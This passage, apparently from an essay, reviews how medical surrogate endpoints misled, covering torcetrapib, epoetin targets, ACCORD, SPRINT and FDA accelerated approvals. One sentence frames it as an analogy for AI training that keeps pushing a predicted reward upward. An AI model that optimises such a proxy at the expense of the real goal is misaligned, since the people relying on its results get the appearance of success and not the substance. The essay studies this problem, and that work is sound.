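| | Torcetrapib and atorvastatin (7,533 patients) | Atorvastatin and placebo (7,534 patients) |
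|---|---|---|
| Change in HDL at 12 months | +34.2 mg/dL | +0.5 mg/dL |
| Change in LDL at 12 months | −21.5 mg/dL | +0.9 mg/dL |
| Change in systolic blood pressure at 12 months | +5.4 mm Hg | +0.9 mm Hg |
| Major cardiovascular event | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| Death from any cause | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Cardiovascular deaths | 49 | 35 |
| Other deaths | 40 | 20 |

HDL rose by 72% and LDL fell by 25% on torcetrapib. But in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007) reported a hazard ratio of 1.58 for death (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19) and 1.25 for major cardiovascular events (1.09 to 1.44).

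Pfizer had planned to follow patients for about four and a half years. On December 1, 2006, after a median follow-up of 550 days, the trial's safety board counted 82 deaths on torcetrapib and 51 without it, according to Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006). Pfizer ended the drug's development the next day. Earlier that week, an executive had told investors that the company was preparing to apply for FDA approval, Patient Care reported. Torcetrapib was never approved or prescribed to patients outside a trial. Clofibrate, like flecainide and encainide, was already on sale when its trial found extra deaths.

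### What went wrong with torcetrapib

Torcetrapib raised patients' levels of aldosterone, an adrenal hormone that makes the kidneys retain sodium and excrete potassium. Patients' sodium rose, their potassium fell, and their blood pressure increased.

The data don't support researchers' suspicion that higher blood pressure explained the deaths. Among patients whose systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) rose by 2.5 points or less, 1.5% died, compared with 0.9% of those whose pressure rose more. Deaths were also more common among patients whose potassium fell more, which fits better with a harmful effect of aldosterone. However, none of these comparisons is randomized, and a small rise in blood pressure may have been a sign of illness, because a failing heart can keep blood pressure down. Neither blood pressure nor aldosterone easily explains why deaths from non-cardiovascular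 causes doubled. Barter and colleagues described the mechanism as unknown.

At least part of the harm probably came from torcetrapib's off-target effects, meaning effects a drug causes by acting on something other than its intended target. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure in rats, which have no CETP to block, so the rise must be off-target. Merck's CETP inhibitor, anacetrapib, raised HDL by 138% and lowered LDL by 40% in a trial of 1,623 patients with coronary disease, without torcetrapib's off-target effects, according to *HDL, Atherosclerosis, and Emerging Therapies*.

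But *High-Density Lipoprotein*, a review of the HDL hypothesis, argues that off-target harm can't be the whole explanation if HDL protects people as much as the population data suggested. It estimates that the fall in LDL should have cut deaths by 25% and the rise in HDL by 75%. The review adds these to a 25% increase in deaths and concludes that off-target effects would have had to raise mortality by about 125%, which it considers highly unlikely.

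The calculation has two errors. The 25% increase was in cardiovascular events, while deaths rose by 58%, and reductions of 25% and 75% can't be added, since that would leave no deaths. If the same estimates apply to events, multiplying the remaining risks gives an expected hazard ratio of 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. Off-target effects would have had to multiply the risk nearly sevenfold to produce the observed 1.25. If the rise in HDL did nothing, they would have had to multiply it by 1.25 / 0.75, or about 1.7, which is still large but much easier to believe. The corrected calculation therefore strengthens the review's case against HDL, but it doesn't show that off-target effects were absent.

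### Raising HDL without torcetrapib

Dalcetrapib, a weaker CETP inhibitor, nearly isolated the effect of raising HDL. It raised HDL by 31 to 40% without changing LDL or raising blood pressure, but it did not improve cardiovascular outcomes.

Eli Lilly's evacetrapib was more potent and improved LDL as well as HDL. Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues compared it with placebo for a median of 26 months in *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease*. A cardiovascular event occurred in 12.9% of patients on the drug and 12.8% of those on placebo, a hazard ratio of 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11). After torcetrapib failed, some cardiologists feared that blocking CETP was itself toxic. This result is evidence against that, since a serious toxic effect should have pushed the ratio well above 1. But the lower LDL did not reduce events, so either the benefit needed longer than 26 months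 to appear, or lowering LDL this way helps patients less than the readings suggest.

Niacin, a B vitamin that raises HDL at high doses, works through a different mechanism. In AIM-HIGH, a trial in patients with cardiovascular disease whose LDL was already low, niacin improved HDL and triglycerides (another blood fat) without reducing cardiovascular events. HPS2-THRIVE tested niacin together with laropiprant, a drug that prevents the flushing niacin causes. The combination reduced major vascular events no more than statins alone did, according to TCTMD's *No More Niacin, Fibrate Combinations With Statins*.

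By then niacin had been on sale for years because it improved cholesterol readings. The FDA had approved two pills that combine niacin with a statin, Advicor in 2001 and Simcor in 2008. It later withdrew approval for using niacin with statins. Its reasoning, quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive, was that the evidence no longer supported the claim that raising HDL or lowering triglycerides with a drug reduces cardiovascular events in patients on statins.

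### What genes can show about a drug target

Genetics can sometimes give researchers an answer sooner than a drug trial. People inherit their gene variants more or less at random, so a variant that raises HDL from birth works a little like a lifelong trial. If HDL protects the heart, carriers should have fewer heart attacks than non-carriers, and smoking or diet shouldn't explain the difference. This method, called Mendelian randomization, requires that the variant affect the disease only through the trait being studied.

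Variants of the CETP gene can't isolate the effect of HDL. *Unravelling HDL* reports that several population studies linked variants that reduce CETP activity to lower cardiovascular risk, but the carriers had lower LDL as well as higher HDL, so their lower risk could come entirely from LDL. Testing HDL itself requires variants that change HDL and leave LDL alone, which is roughly the comparison that the dalcetrapib trial made with a drug.

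The CETP studies also can't show what torcetrapib does apart from its effect on CETP. People born with little CETP haven't taken the drug, so their health can't show how it affects aldosterone. Brody, Sitlani and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* that genetic analyses of CETP alone had failed to reproduce any of the drug's adverse effects.

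Researchers also measured roughly 1,000 proteins in blood samples from ILLUMINATE and found that 200 had changed after three months on torcetrapib. They set aside those that a change in blood fats would explain and used genetic variants to estimate how the others affect health. Seventeen appeared to affect at least one disease or risk factor, and four of these were linked to higher blood pressure, which the drug had also caused. This suggests that testing a few hundred blood samples might have revealed the danger before 15,000 people enrolled, although the researchers already knew what they were looking for. The result for one of the four proteins is also puzzling, because low levels of it were associated with higher blood pressure, yet sildenafil, which blocks the same protein, lowers blood pressure.

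Even good genetic evidence for a target doesn't guarantee that a drug will work. Lipoprotein(a) is an LDL-like particle whose level is mostly inherited, and genetic studies had long indicated that it causes heart disease. The drug pelacarsen lowered it by an average of 78%, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026). But Campbell's *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials* (2026) reported in November that the drug did not significantly reduce the combined number of cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks, strokes and urgent coronary procedures in 8,323 patients with cardiovascular disease and high lipoprotein(a). One possible reason is that genetic studies measure the effect of lifelong exposure, whereas these patients started treatment after decades of damage.

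### Where lower LDL did mean fewer deaths

The clofibrate result nearly led medicine to the wrong conclusion about LDL. Junod describes general pessimism about cholesterol drugs after the WHO trial. Amid this pessimism, Merck stopped its trials of lovastatin, an early statin, after hearing rumours that a similar compound had caused cancer in dogs.

Opinion shifted after a trial of another drug, cholestyramine, was published in 1984. Cholestyramine stays in the gut and binds bile acids, and the liver uses up cholesterol to replace them. Among 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol, the drug reduced heart attacks and coronary deaths by 19% over an average of 7.4 years. The FDA then approved lovastatin, which went on sale in 1987, based on its effect on LDL.

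Outcome trials of statins followed, and most of them supported the decision. In *WOSCOPS* (1995), 6,595 men with no previous heart attack took pravastatin or placebo for about five years, and the pravastatin group had 31% fewer heart attacks and coronary deaths and 22% fewer deaths from any cause. In lovastatin's own large prevention trial, published in 1998 after the drug had been on sale for eleven years, it reduced first major coronary events by 37%. *Landscape of Statin as a Cornerstone in Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, which tabulates these trials, also lists a weaker result. Among 10,355 patients with high blood pressure, pravastatin reduced coronary events by only 9%, which could have been due to chance.

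Trials of older drugs show that fewer heart attacks do not always mean fewer deaths. Gemfibrozil, from the same family as clofibrate, reduced coronary disease by 34% in 4,081 Finnish men, but total deaths did not differ between the groups, according to *Undertreatment or Overtreatment With Statins*. Pooled results from early cholesterol trials showed substantially more deaths from causes other than coronary disease in the drug trials, but not in the diet trials. The drugs themselves therefore seem a more likely cause of those extra deaths than lower cholesterol. Statins also have off-target effects, including muscle damage that in rare cases leads to kidney failure, but their benefit is much larger than the harm.

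The same drop in LDL cholesterol can also mean different things for different drugs. LDL cholesterol is the amount of cholesterol that LDL particles carry, not the number of particles. Each particle has one molecule of the protein apolipoprotein B, so measuring that protein gives a rough count. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* reports that in an early study of torcetrapib in healthy volunteers, LDL cholesterol fell by up to 42% but apolipoprotein B by only 26%. Part of the drop in LDL cholesterol therefore came from particles carrying less cholesterol, rather than from there being fewer particles. If the number of particles matters more to the arteries than their cholesterol content, the LDL reading overstated torcetrapib's benefit, even without any off-target harm.

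Enlicitide, a new pill from Merck, lowers the two measurements by more similar amounts. It blocks PCSK9, a protein that destroys the receptors the liver uses to remove LDL from the blood, so the liver clears whole particles. In a trial of 301 patients already on statins, LDL cholesterol fell by 64.6% and apolipoprotein B by 54.6%, according to Fierce Biotech's *Merck dives into detailed phase 3 data*. LDL fell by 36.5% in patients who took ezetimibe, which blocks cholesterol absorption in the gut, with another LDL-lowering drug. The trial measured LDL after eight weeks and was far too small to detect a difference in heart attacks.

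LDL is therefore a fair guide for drugs that make the liver clear more of it and do little else. It is a poor guide for drugs that change the reading by another route or cause harm of their own, and it is impossible to tell from the reading which kind of drug a patient is taking. Developers of CETP inhibitors have changed their approach accordingly. NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026) presents its drug obicetrapib as a way to lower LDL rather than raise HDL. Obicetrapib lowers LDL by about 40%, and the company reports 21% fewer major cardiovascular events over one year in one of its trials, according to MarketBeat's *NewAmsterdam Pharma Maps Obicetrapib Strategy as PREVAIL Interim Nears*. PREVAIL, a trial of about 10,000 patients designed to measure those events, is still blinded, and its safety board expects to review the first results in early 2027.

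## Does pushing a surrogate further make the harm worse?

Most of the trials described so far compared a drug with a placebo, so they don't show what pushing the surrogate further would have done. That question matters for AI because training keeps pushing the predicted reward up. The closest test in medicine is a target trial, which randomly assigns patients to a more or a less ambitious level of the same surrogate. Doctors adjust each patient's treatment to try to reach the assigned level, and comparing the groups shows whether extra improvement in S brings extra improvement in Y.

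Researchers have run large trials of this kind for haemoglobin, blood sugar and blood pressure. People with healthier readings on each of these measures had tended to have fewer heart attacks and live longer.

### Haemoglobin in kidney disease

Haemoglobin is the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen. Patients with chronic kidney disease often become anaemic because failing kidneys make too little erythropoietin, the hormone that prompts the body to produce red cells. Epoetin, a manufactured version of the hormone, raises their haemoglobin and makes them feel better. Observational studies and small trials had linked levels above 12 grams per decilitre (g/dL) with fewer cardiovascular complications and deaths, so aiming for a normal level seemed more sensible than a partial correction.

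The Normal Hematocrit Trial tested this in 1,265 dialysis patients with heart disease. *The health-related quality of life was not improved by targeting higher hemoglobin* (Coyne, 2012) reports that the investigators expected a hemoglobin target of 13–15 g/dL to save lives compared with a target of 9–11. They stopped the trial early. Deaths and heart attacks were more common with the higher target (risk ratio 1.3), though the difference was not statistically significant. A commentary, *Normal vs. Low Hematocrit Values in Patients with Cardiac Disease Receiving Hemodialysis* (1998), reports that mortality after one and two years was 7% higher with the higher target.

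Yet the surrogate still predicted survival within the trial. Haematocrit, the share of blood volume made up of red cells, rises and falls with haemoglobin. *Treating anemia of chronic kidney disease in the primary care setting* reports that the patients with the highest haematocrit had the lowest death rates, even though the group assigned to the higher target did worse.

CHOIR, a trial of 1,432 patients who were not on dialysis, gave a clearer result. *Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Singh, Szczech and colleagues, 2006) compared a hemoglobin target of 13.5 g/dL with one of 11.3. Patients in the higher group reached only 12.6 on average. Over a median of 16 months, 125 of the 715 patients in the higher group (17.5%) died, had a heart attack or stroke, or were hospitalized with heart failure, compared with 97 of 717 (13.5%) in the lower group. That is one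 extra event for every 25 patients, with a hazard ratio of 1.34 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.74). Quality of life improved about equally in both groups.

The safety board ended CHOIR because the chance of eventually showing a benefit had fallen below 5%. The evidence of harm has some weaknesses. Doctors and patients knew who was in which group, 38% of patients left early without an event, and slightly more patients in the higher-target group had a history of high blood pressure. None of the four kinds of event differed significantly on its own, although deaths and heart failure were both considerably more common in the higher-target group.

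CREATE, a smaller trial of 603 patients, found a difference in the same direction, but it could easily be due to chance. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 19.3% of patients with a hemoglobin target of 13–15 g/dL had a first cardiovascular event, compared with 15.6% of those with a lower target.

TREAT was the largest of the haemoglobin trials, with 4,038 patients who had diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia. Half received darbepoetin, a relative of epoetin, to raise their haemoglobin to about 13 g/dL. The others received a placebo, and were given darbepoetin only if their haemoglobin fell below 9 g/dL. *Erythropoiesis-stimulating agent dosing, haemoglobin and ferritin levels in UK haemodialysis patients 2005–13* gives a hazard ratio of 1.05 (0.94 to 1.17) for death or a cardiovascular event, which is close to no difference. But strokes were nearly twice as common on darbepoetin, with a hazard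 ratio of 1.92 (1.38 to 2.68). After these trials, UK guidelines lowered the target to 10–12 g/dL.

Researchers disagree about whether the higher targets caused more deaths overall. Goodkin (2009), in *The normal hematocrit cardiac trial revisited*, pooled the Normal Hematocrit Trial with eight later trials and found more deaths and more blood-clotting events at higher targets. The *Renal association clinical practice guideline on Anaemia of Chronic Kidney Disease* cites pooled results that show no significant difference in deaths among patients on or off dialysis, but 24% more cardiovascular events at higher targets among those not on dialysis. The evidence for cardiovascular harm is therefore firmer than the evidence for extra deaths.

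### Blood sugar in type 2 diabetes

Doctors monitor diabetes by measuring glycated haemoglobin, or A1C, the percentage of haemoglobin with glucose attached. It reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. In observational studies, each extra percentage point of A1C was associated with a 12 to 14% higher risk of death.

*Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (ACCORD Study Group, 2008) reports the ACCORD trial, which randomly assigned 10,251 patients with diabetes and a high risk of heart disease to an A1C target of either below 6.0% or 7.0–7.9%. Within a year, median A1C had settled at 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group. Based on observational studies, a gap that size should have reduced deaths by about an eighth. Instead, 257 patients died in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group. The hazard ratio was 1.22 (1.01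 to 1.46), with one extra death for every 95 patients treated for three and a half years. The investigators stopped the intensive treatment in February 2008, 17 months early.

The tighter target prevented some non-fatal heart attacks, which occurred in 3.6% of the intensive group and 4.6% of the standard group. But more patients in the intensive group died of cardiovascular causes (2.6% against 1.8%). The strategy would have looked successful in a trial that counted only non-fatal heart attacks.

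The excess of deaths is less certain in ACCORD than in CAST. ACCORD's P value was 0.04, with no correction for the safety committee's repeated checks. The investigators also ran 15 tests on secondary outcomes and subgroups, and calculated a 54% probability that at least one would look significant by chance.

Two other trials compared tighter with looser control of blood sugar. *Intensive Blood Glucose Control and Vascular Outcomes* (2008) reports that ADVANCE enrolled 11,140 patients and aimed for 6.5% or less in the tighter-control group. That group took gliclazide, a pill that makes the pancreas release more insulin, plus other drugs as needed. VADT enrolled 1,791 patients, nearly all men. The figures below come from *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*.

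| | ACCORD | ADVANCE | VADT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median A1C at entry | 8.1% | 7.2% | 9.5% |
| Median A1C reached, intensive and standard | 6.4% and 7.5% | 6.4% and 7.0% | 6.9% and 8.4% |
| Deaths from any cause, intensive against standard | 22% higher | 7% lower (not significant) | 6.5% higher (not significant) |
| Severe low blood sugar, intensive and standard | 16.2% and 5.1% | 2.7% and 1.0% | 21.1% and 9.9% |

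The intensive groups in ACCORD and ADVANCE reached the same A1C, but only ACCORD had excess deaths, so an A1C of 6.4% is unlikely to be lethal in itself. The A1C gap between treatment groups was smaller in ADVANCE, at 0.6 points against 1.1 in ACCORD. But if the harm in ACCORD came from the lower A1C and grew in proportion to the gap, ADVANCE should have had about 11% more deaths in its intensive group, and it had 7% fewer.

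The trials also differed in how far and how fast doctors lowered HbA1c. ADVANCE patients started closer to the target and had to come down by less than one point, while ACCORD patients came down by 1.7 points, about 1.4 of them in the first four months. But ACCORD's patients were at high risk and had had diabetes longer, and no trial randomized how fast HbA1c fell.

Low blood sugar, or hypoglycaemia, is often suspected because severe episodes can trigger dangerous heart rhythms. *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* attributes the excess deaths in ACCORD to it. The trial data give this limited support. Patients in the intensive group had three times as many severe episodes, but the committee that classified deaths judged only one death in each group to be probably related to hypoglycaemia, and the investigators' exploratory analysis of severe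 episodes did not explain the excess. VADT patients had even more episodes than ACCORD patients, but deaths differed little between the VADT treatment groups.

### Blood pressure

SPRINT enrolled 9,361 people aged 50 or over who had high blood pressure and a raised risk of heart disease but not diabetes. Investigators randomly assigned them to a systolic pressure target of below 120 mm Hg or below 140. After a year, average systolic pressure was 121.4 in the intensive group and 136.2 in the standard group, according to *Lipids, blood pressure and kidney update 2015*.

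Lowering blood pressure further helped patients in this trial. The intensive group had 25% fewer heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular events and 27% fewer deaths from any cause, according to *Review of Blood Pressure Control in Vulnerable Older Adults*. Among patients aged 75 or over, who might be expected to tolerate low pressure worst, deaths fell by 33%. The investigators stopped the trial after about three years because the benefit was clear. Trials stopped early for benefit tend to overstate it because they stop when the gap is wide, but the estimated benefit would have to shrink a great deal to reach zero.

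Later follow-up also suggests that the lower blood pressure itself reduced deaths. *Long‐term mortality in the SPRINT cohort* (Jaeger, Gaussoin and colleagues, 2025) reports that patients' blood pressure rose again after the trial ended, and that the reduction in deaths had shrunk in an analysis with about four more years of follow-up.

ACCORD also tested the same two targets in people with diabetes. It randomized 4,733 of its patients to a systolic pressure below 120 or below 140, and the tighter target did not reduce cardiovascular events, according to *New Trends in the Diagnosis and Management of Hypertension*. That comparison had about half as many patients as SPRINT, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

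Neither trial shows at what point lowering blood pressure further becomes harmful. *Clinical benefit of systolic blood pressure within the target range among patients* compared patients in the two trials by the pressure they actually reached, after matching them on other characteristics. The benefit persisted down to 110–120 mm Hg, and patients with very low pressures had more cardiovascular events and deaths. But the trials did not randomize patients to those very low pressures, and serious illness can itself lower blood pressure.

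### Was it the dose or the level?

More ambitious targets gave no overall benefit in TREAT, came with more deaths in ACCORD and prevented deaths in SPRINT. Doctors reach tighter targets with higher doses and more drugs, which may do harm of their own. The results in TREAT and ACCORD therefore don't necessarily mean that doctors pushed haemoglobin and blood sugar past a safe range.

In CHOIR, patients in the higher-target group took an average of 11,215 units of epoetin a week, compared with 6,276 in the lower-target group, nearly twice the dose for an extra 1.3 g/dL of haemoglobin. Patients in ACCORD's intensive group took more of every class of glucose-lowering drug, and their doctors changed the regimen 4.4 times a year, compared with 2.0 in the standard group. Extra drugs are not always harmful, since SPRINT's intensive group did better while taking an average of 2.8 blood-pressure drugs,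 compared with 1.8 in the standard group. Whether extra drugs cause harm depends on what they do besides moving the surrogate, as it did with drugs that lower LDL cholesterol.

Treating to a target also gives the most drug to the patients who respond to it least. If a patient's haemoglobin stays low, the doctor keeps raising the dose, so the patient ends up with a large dose and little improvement in the surrogate. Several researchers have reanalysed the trial data to see whether the harm fell mainly on such patients. These comparisons are not randomized, because the trials randomly assigned each patient's target but not whether the patient reached it.

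*Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality* (Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues, 2010) examined how deaths in ACCORD varied with patients' A1C. Each extra point of average A1C was associated with a 66% higher risk of death in the intensive group and a 14% higher risk in the standard group, though the 14% could be due to chance. Intensive treatment appeared more dangerous than standard treatment only among patients whose average A1C stayed above 7%. Patients whose A1C fell well in the first year died at about the same rate in both groups. Riddle and colleagues concluded that low blood sugar readings were unlikely to be the main cause of the deaths, and that something about failing to reach the target was a likelier cause.

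However, the same pattern can appear even if the strategy harms everyone equally. Suppose that 60% of patients respond easily to treatment and 40% resist it, and that under standard treatment 3% of the first group and 6% of the second would die, or 4.2% overall. If intensive treatment raises everyone's risk by 22%, then 3.7% of patients who reach the intensive target die, as do 7.3% of those who miss it. Compared with the standard group's 4.2%, all the harm seems to fall on the patients who missed the target, though everyone's risk rose by the same proportion. The standard group can't be divided in the same way, since a patient there may have an A1C of 7.5% only because the doctor was aiming for it.

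CAST had the same difficulty, because patients whose extra heartbeats were easy to suppress had healthier hearts to begin with. Riddle and colleagues adjusted for many characteristics of the patients and clinics, but could include only those the trial had recorded, so they advised caution.

*Secondary analysis of the choir trial epoetin-α dose and achieved hemoglobin outcomes* (Szczech, Barnhart and colleagues, 2008) found a similar pattern in CHOIR. Patients who reached their target did better than those who did not, and among those who reached it, the higher target carried no detectable extra risk. High doses of epoetin were associated with more events. *The Korean Clinical Research Center for End-Stage Renal Disease Study*, an observational study of 1,276 dialysis patients, also found a link between high doses and harm. Patients with haemoglobin below 10 g/dL despite a high dose had 2.25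 times the risk of death of patients at 10–11 g/dL on a lower dose. But sicker patients respond less to epoetin and so receive more of it, which would link high doses with deaths even if the drug were harmless. Goodkin notes that analyses of dose have given conflicting results for kidney patients, and he considers the mechanism of harm unproven.

Shakiba, Nazemipour and colleagues (2023) reanalysed ACCORD in *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* and estimated that intensive therapy reduced deaths, the opposite of the trial's original result. They argue that conventional methods go wrong when a patient's condition affects the treatment and earlier treatment affects the condition, so they modelled 15 follow-up visits and adjusted for patients who switched treatment. Their estimate depends on the trial having recorded everything that led doctors to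 change a patient's drugs. Comparing the 257 deaths under intensive therapy with the 203 under standard therapy doesn't depend on this, because the trial assigned patients at random. That comparison measures the effect of giving patients a tighter target, which is what a doctor has to decide whether to do.

To separate the effect of the drug dose from that of the haemoglobin level, investigators would have to vary the target while limiting the dose. *Evaluating Darbepoetin Treatment Strategies for Managing Anaemia in Haemodialysis Patients* imitated such a trial with the records of 8,628 UK dialysis patients. The researchers capped the weekly dose and left out patients with marked resistance to the drug, the group that the CHOIR analysis suggested was most at risk. Compared with a target of 9.5–11.5 g/dL, the hazard ratio for death over eight months was 0.92 (0.75 to 1.12) for a target of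 10.5–12.5 and 1.20 (0.94 to 1.54) for a target of 12.5–14.5. The interval for the highest target includes both no effect and a harm as large as the one in CHOIR, so the study didn't show that this target was safe even with a capped dose.

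## How often do surrogates mislead, and where have they worked?

Flecainide, clofibrate and torcetrapib are well known because they went wrong, so they can't show how often surrogates mislead. Drugs that improve a surrogate and then lengthen lives as expected rarely get case histories. Estimating a failure rate requires a sample of drugs chosen without regard to their outcomes.

Accelerated approvals, which the FDA has granted since 1992, come closest to such a list. But they leave out torcetrapib, which never won approval, and every drug approved on a validated surrogate. They also lean heavily towards cancer, which accounted for 156 of the 206 accelerated approvals between 2013 and 2024, according to AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals*.

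### What became of the drugs

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) covers 129 cancer indications (one drug for one disease) that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2013 and 2023. Of the 46 with more than five years of follow-up, the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, 10 had been withdrawn, and 7 still had no final decision after a median of 6.3 years. Only 20 of the 46 (43%) had improved survival or quality of life in a confirmatory trial.

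Both figures are correct because the FDA does not require evidence of longer or better life before it converts an approval. Nine of the 29 converted indications had shown neither. Among the 20 that had shown a benefit, 7 improved both survival and quality of life, 7 improved survival alone and 6 improved quality of life alone, according to *Less Than Half of Recently Approved Cancer Drugs Show a Clinical Benefit* (Mauro, 2024). So 14 of the 46, or 30%, had been shown to lengthen lives.

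Liu and colleagues also examined all 48 conversions from the decade, including those with shorter follow-up. The FDA based 19 on overall survival, 21 on progression-free survival or a similar measure, and 7 on tumour shrinkage. It granted the remaining one despite a negative trial. A drug could therefore win early approval by shrinking tumours and keep it by delaying their growth, without anyone showing that patients lived longer.

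In 30 of the 48 cases the converted indication also differed from the original one, often after a confirmatory trial in patients at an earlier stage of treatment. This can benefit those patients, but it doesn't show whether the drug helps the patients it was first approved for.

The commonly quoted failure rate of 57% counts the seven indications with unfinished trials as failures. Without them, 20 of 39 indications (51%) showed a benefit, which makes the failure rate 49%.

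Later counts give similar results. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) followed 90 cancer indications that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. Randomized trials had shown a survival benefit for 27 and none for 30, and the effect on survival was unknown for the other 33. The FDA had converted 51 of the 90 to regular approval, and 25 of those had evidence of longer survival. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* goes back to 1992 and finds a survival gain in 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials behind conversions. The FDA converted the drugs with a survival gain faster, after a median of 2.15 years compared with 3.70 for the rest.

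Fewer accelerated approvals have been resolved outside cancer. The research group that published the 2024 cancer study found 50 non-cancer products with accelerated approval, a quarter of them vaccines, for 26 diseases. The FDA had converted 19 to regular approval, relying on clinical outcomes for 9 and surrogates for 10. *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, by Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that supports the pathway, covers all diseases.

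| Count | Approvals covered | Total | Converted | Withdrawn | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Cancer, 2013–2017 | 46 | 29 | 10 | 7 |
| Naci and colleagues | Cancer, 2012–2020 | 90 | 51 | 16 | 23 |
| *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* | Cancer, 1992–2022 | 166 | 102 | 30 | 34 |
| AJMC | Other diseases, 2013–2024 | 50 | 19 | 3 | 28 |
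| Friends of Cancer Research | All diseases, 1992–2024 | 344 | 189 | 45 | 110 |

The rows overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Friends of Cancer Research treats a conversion as proof of benefit, but about a third of the converted cancer indications in the 2024 study had not been shown to improve survival or quality of life.

### Unproven drugs and harmful drugs

Failing to demonstrate a survival benefit is very different from showing that a drug has none. BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice* made this point after the 2024 study, when some headlines announced that Americans were paying for useless drugs. Of the 33 indications that Naci and colleagues classed as unknown, 11 had only single-arm trials, in which every patient takes the drug, and 9 had survival data not yet mature. Even a finished randomized trial can miss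 a real survival gain if patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug once their cancer grows.

A trial that measures survival properly can also find no benefit. In TROPION-Breast01, 732 patients with advanced breast cancer received either datopotamab deruxtecan, an antibody that carries chemotherapy to tumour cells, or standard chemotherapy. The hazard ratio for progression or death was 0.63, a large improvement, but the hazard ratio for death was 1.01, according to *FDA and EMA approval of datopotamab-deruxtecan*. The improvement in the surrogate did not lead to longer survival, though there was no sign that the drug increased deaths.

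Proven harm is much rarer in these counts. Precision AQ's *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, a consultancy's review of 291 approvals up to 2025, found published reasons for 37 withdrawals. About 20 followed a confirmatory trial that did not verify the benefit, and 10 happened because nobody had run a confirmatory trial. Safety played a part in six withdrawals, or 2% of all the approvals. Naci and colleagues modelled survival and estimated that treatment reduced patients' life-years in 4 of their 90 indications. They used each trial's best estimate whether or not it was statistically significant, so some of the four may be due to chance.

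These low figures probably understate the harm, because single-arm trials, like the early safety records on flecainide and encainide, can't reveal excess deaths. According to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, 23 of the 31 cancer indications withdrawn in the United States by August 2025 had been approved on single-arm trials. In the median case, tumours had shrunk in 24% of patients, and the 23 indications stayed on the market for an average of five years.

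### Cancer drugs that delayed the disease while more patients died

Venetoclax blocks BCL-2, a protein that keeps some cancer cells alive, and is an established treatment for certain leukaemias. The BELLINI trial tested it in 291 patients whose multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, had returned or resisted treatment. All took two standard drugs, and two-thirds also took venetoclax.

Median progression-free survival was 22.4 months with venetoclax and 11.5 without it. The hazard ratio was 0.63, the same as in the datopotamab trial. But in March 2019 the FDA warned doctors that 41 of the 194 patients on venetoclax had died (21%), compared with 11 of 97 on placebo (11%). The hazard ratio for death was 2.03 (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 3.94). Eight patients on venetoclax died of infections that began during treatment, and none on placebo did. With nearly four years of follow-up,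 the hazard ratio for death fell to about 1.2, with an interval that included no difference. The early figure may have exaggerated the danger, but venetoclax still showed no survival benefit.

A surrogate that includes death can improve while deaths rise, because growth of the cancer is usually a far more common first event than death. Suppose that in one year the cancer grows in 50 of 100 patients on the old treatment, and another 4 die before it grows. Among 100 patients on the new drug, it grows in 28 and another 12 die first. The new drug has 40 events to the old treatment's 54, so it looks about a quarter better even though it tripled the deaths that came before any growth.

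Regulators faced the same problem with a whole class of drugs, the PI3K inhibitors, which block an enzyme that helps cancerous white blood cells survive. The FDA approved four of them for blood cancers between 2014 and 2021. The first was idelalisib. In an early trial in relapsed chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, median progression-free survival was 19.4 months with idelalisib and rituximab, an antibody, against 6.5 months with rituximab alone (hazard ratio 0.15). Patients given idelalisib also lived longer. The FDA granted idelalisib accelerated approval for two slow-growing lymphomas based on a single-arm trial of 98 patients, in which tumours shrank in a little over half.

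Later trials added the drugs to other treatments or compared them with alternatives. In *FDA Introductory Comments*, Gormley (2022) described the deaths to an advisory committee.

| Trial and drug | Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths in the comparison group | Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 312-0123, idelalisib | Untreated leukaemia | 12 of 157 | 4 of 154 | 3.34 (1.08–10.39) |
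| 313-0124, idelalisib | Treated slow-growing lymphoma | 10 of 191 | 1 of 95 | 4.74 (0.60–37.12) |
| 313-0125, idelalisib | Treated slow-growing lymphoma | 27 of 320 | 9 of 155 | 1.51 (0.71–3.23) |
| DUO, duvelisib | Treated leukaemia | 80 of 160 | 70 of 159 | 1.09 (0.79–1.51) |
| CHRONOS-3, copanlisib | Treated slow-growing lymphoma | 56 of 307 | 32 of 151 | 0.87 (0.57–1.35) |
| UNITY-CLL, umbralisib with an antibody | Treated and untreated leukaemia | Not given | Not given | 1.23 |

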